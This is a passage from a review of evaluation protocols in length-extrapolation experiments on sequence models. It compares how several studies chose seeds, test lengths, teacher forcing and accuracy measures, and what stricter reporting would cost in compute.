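| Parity | 3 to 40 bits | 256 bits | 5+3 and 7+1: 100 ± 0% | 50.1 ± 1.6% |
| Tracking five items as pairs swap places | 32 operations | 256 operations | 4+4: 97.3 ± 2.8% | 0.9 ± 0.3% |
| Arithmetic without brackets, dropping multiples of five | shorter expressions | length 63 | 6+2: 93.4 ± 5.7% | 33.2 ± 2.3% |

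A different division did best on each of the three tasks, so any single division would score below the table's figures on at least two of them. The 7+1 division was perfect on parity but at chance on tracking swaps, where accuracy rose with the number of decoder layers.

The central claim has stronger support than three seeds alone would provide. When Zhang and colleagues removed the connection that carries results from one symbol to the next, performance on parity and swap tracking fell to chance however the layers were divided. The difference between designs with and without this connection is so large and consistent across settings that more seeds would be unlikely to overturn it. More seeds would help test the smaller claims, such as which division is best for arithmetic.

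### Supplying the correct earlier symbols

Transformers that write their answers one symbol at a time are usually trained with teacher forcing, in which the network is given the correct earlier symbols instead of its own. Zhang and colleagues trained this way. An experimenter can also use teacher forcing in a test, and its effect on the score depends on the measure.

Whole-output accuracy is the same whether the network is given the correct earlier symbols or its own, provided it always writes its most probable symbol. Its own symbols are all correct until its first mistake, so the two tests are identical up to that point, and a single mistake makes the whole output wrong in both.

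Per-symbol accuracy can depend heavily on whether the network is given the correct earlier symbols or its own earlier outputs. Suppose a network copying 400 digits gets 99% of them right when given the correct earlier digits, but when given its own outputs, it loses its place at the first mistake and guesses from then on. In the second test, it would get only about 32% of digits right. Its whole-output accuracy would be about 2% in both tests.

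Supplying correct symbols during a test can also remove the hard part of a task. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, trained some networks to read a list of numbers and then write out every running total. For 2, 1, 0, 3, 4, the totals modulo 5 are 2, 3, 3, 1, 0. If a test supplies each correct total before asking for the next, the network only has to find the next number in the list and add it. It never has to carry its own total through the sequence, however long the list is.

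In their main experiments, Delétang and colleagues avoided the problem by giving the networks no answers as input, whether the networks' own or the correct ones. Goo and colleagues did the same, although their networks learned from the correct total at every position during training.

Rauba, Fanconi and van der Schaar (2026), in *Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models*, adapted the Tiny Recursive Model, the design from the Sudoku test, to generate one character at a time. They compared it with other designs that run the same number of layers per character. Each network generated complete answers, always taking the most probable character, and they measured accuracy for whole outputs, individual symbols and each quarter of the answer. The accuracy by quarter shows where mistakes build up.

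At length 10, an ordinary transformer got 80% of characters right in addition, a Universal Transformer 66%, and the adapted model 12%, about what guessing a digit would give. The first two copied and reversed perfectly, while the adapted model stayed near 10% on both tasks. Because it couldn't copy even ten characters, its failures on longer inputs wouldn't show a specific problem with extrapolation. If errors were independent, the ordinary transformer's 80% in addition would mean that only about one ten-character answer in ten was entirely right.

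### The protocols side by side

The following table sets out the main choices in five of these studies.

| Choice | Delétang and colleagues | Kuo and colleagues | Goo and colleagues | Altabaa and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training lengths | 1–40 | below 20 | 1–40 | 8–32 | 3–40 for parity, 32 for swaps |
| Longest test | 500 | 60 | 320 | 256 | 256 for parity and swaps |
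| Ratio | 12.5 | about 3 | 8 | 8 | 6.4 for parity, 8 for swaps |
| Measure | symbols right | whole answers right | final total right | above 90% at every size, after correction for guessing | final state right, for swaps |
| Seeds per setting | 10 | 32 for addition, 18 for other tasks | 7 for main designs, 3 for others | 5 | 3 |
| Main result | best run | average and spread | every run, average and spread | largest horizon of any run | average and spread |
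| Use of long-problem answers in selection | picks the run | picks the number of loops in one of two scores | helped pick the correction strength | picks the run and the design | needed to find the best division of layers |

Protocols have improved in several ways since the Neural GPU. All five studies state how many seeds they used, and all tested at several lengths, so readers can see where accuracy falls. Three give a spread with their main result, and Delétang and colleagues give one in an appendix. The largest ratio of test length to training length is 12.5, far below the hundredfold increase that Kaiser and Sutskever tried. Researchers still choose the maximum test length themselves, which Lan and colleagues' BLISS index was meant to prevent.

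Other good practices remain rare in this group. Only Kuo and colleagues trained more than ten seeds per setting, and only Goo and colleagues reported the score of every run. None of the five studies has a success rate as its main result, though most included enough trained networks to calculate one.

The headline scores also don't cover structured inputs. This matters less for parity and running totals, for the same reason as with prefix sums, but more for addition. Only about one in 51,000 random 60-bit sums, the longest in Kuo and colleagues' range, has a carry chain of 20 or more columns, so a test on such sums would rarely include the carries that most Neural GPUs failed on.

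### What stricter protocols cost

Counting the successful runs would improve reporting and require no more training. Delétang and colleagues already had ten seeds for every setting, and Altabaa and colleagues had 135 runs per task.

Testing on structured inputs also takes little computation. Goo and colleagues trained each network on 2.56 million sequences and used 1024 for a test at one length. Another thousand sequences built around a hard step would add 0.04% to the number of sequences processed. The effort is mostly in thinking of the hard cases.

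Computing time grows in direct proportion to the number of seeds. One of Kuo and colleagues' runs typically took less than four hours on a single data-centre graphics processor. They trained with four schedules, using 32 seeds on addition and 18 on each of three other tasks, which makes 344 runs, or up to about 1,400 processor hours. Three seeds everywhere would have taken less than 200 hours but given almost no information about the spread between runs, which was the study's main subject.

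Comparing success rates takes a similar number of runs. If one method works in 50% of runs and another in 80%, an experimenter needs about 39 runs of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. With networks like Kuo and colleagues', those runs would take up to about 310 hours for one comparison on one task. For the tape network on binary addition, Delétang and colleagues had already used more than 800 processor hours on 180 runs, most of them with different settings.

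Ebrahimi and colleagues made more than 200,000 training runs, but their criterion for success was lenient. They mainly wanted to find out how much data a network needs when test sequences are no longer than training sequences. For each amount of data they tried three learning rates with five seeds, and counted the task as learned if any of the 15 runs succeeded. A success rate of only 4.5% per run would give an even chance of passing. They describe the aim as learning a task "reliably", but their figures show how much data makes success possible, which may be much less than the amount that makes it likely.

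Their study suggests an easier way to predict extrapolation. They measured how much training on one length helps a network at other lengths within the training range, and found that this transfer is closely correlated with the ability to handle longer sequences. Recurrent networks shared what they learned between lengths, while transformers largely learned each length separately. If the correlation also holds across training runs of a single architecture, an experimenter could use it to choose among those runs without needing answers to long problems.

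When a search has already found a promising design, researchers can limit the extra runs to that design. Only one combination solved Altabaa and colleagues' bracket task. Running it with 30 new seeds would add 22% to the 135 runs already made for that task, and would show whether the combination works about once in five attempts or almost never.
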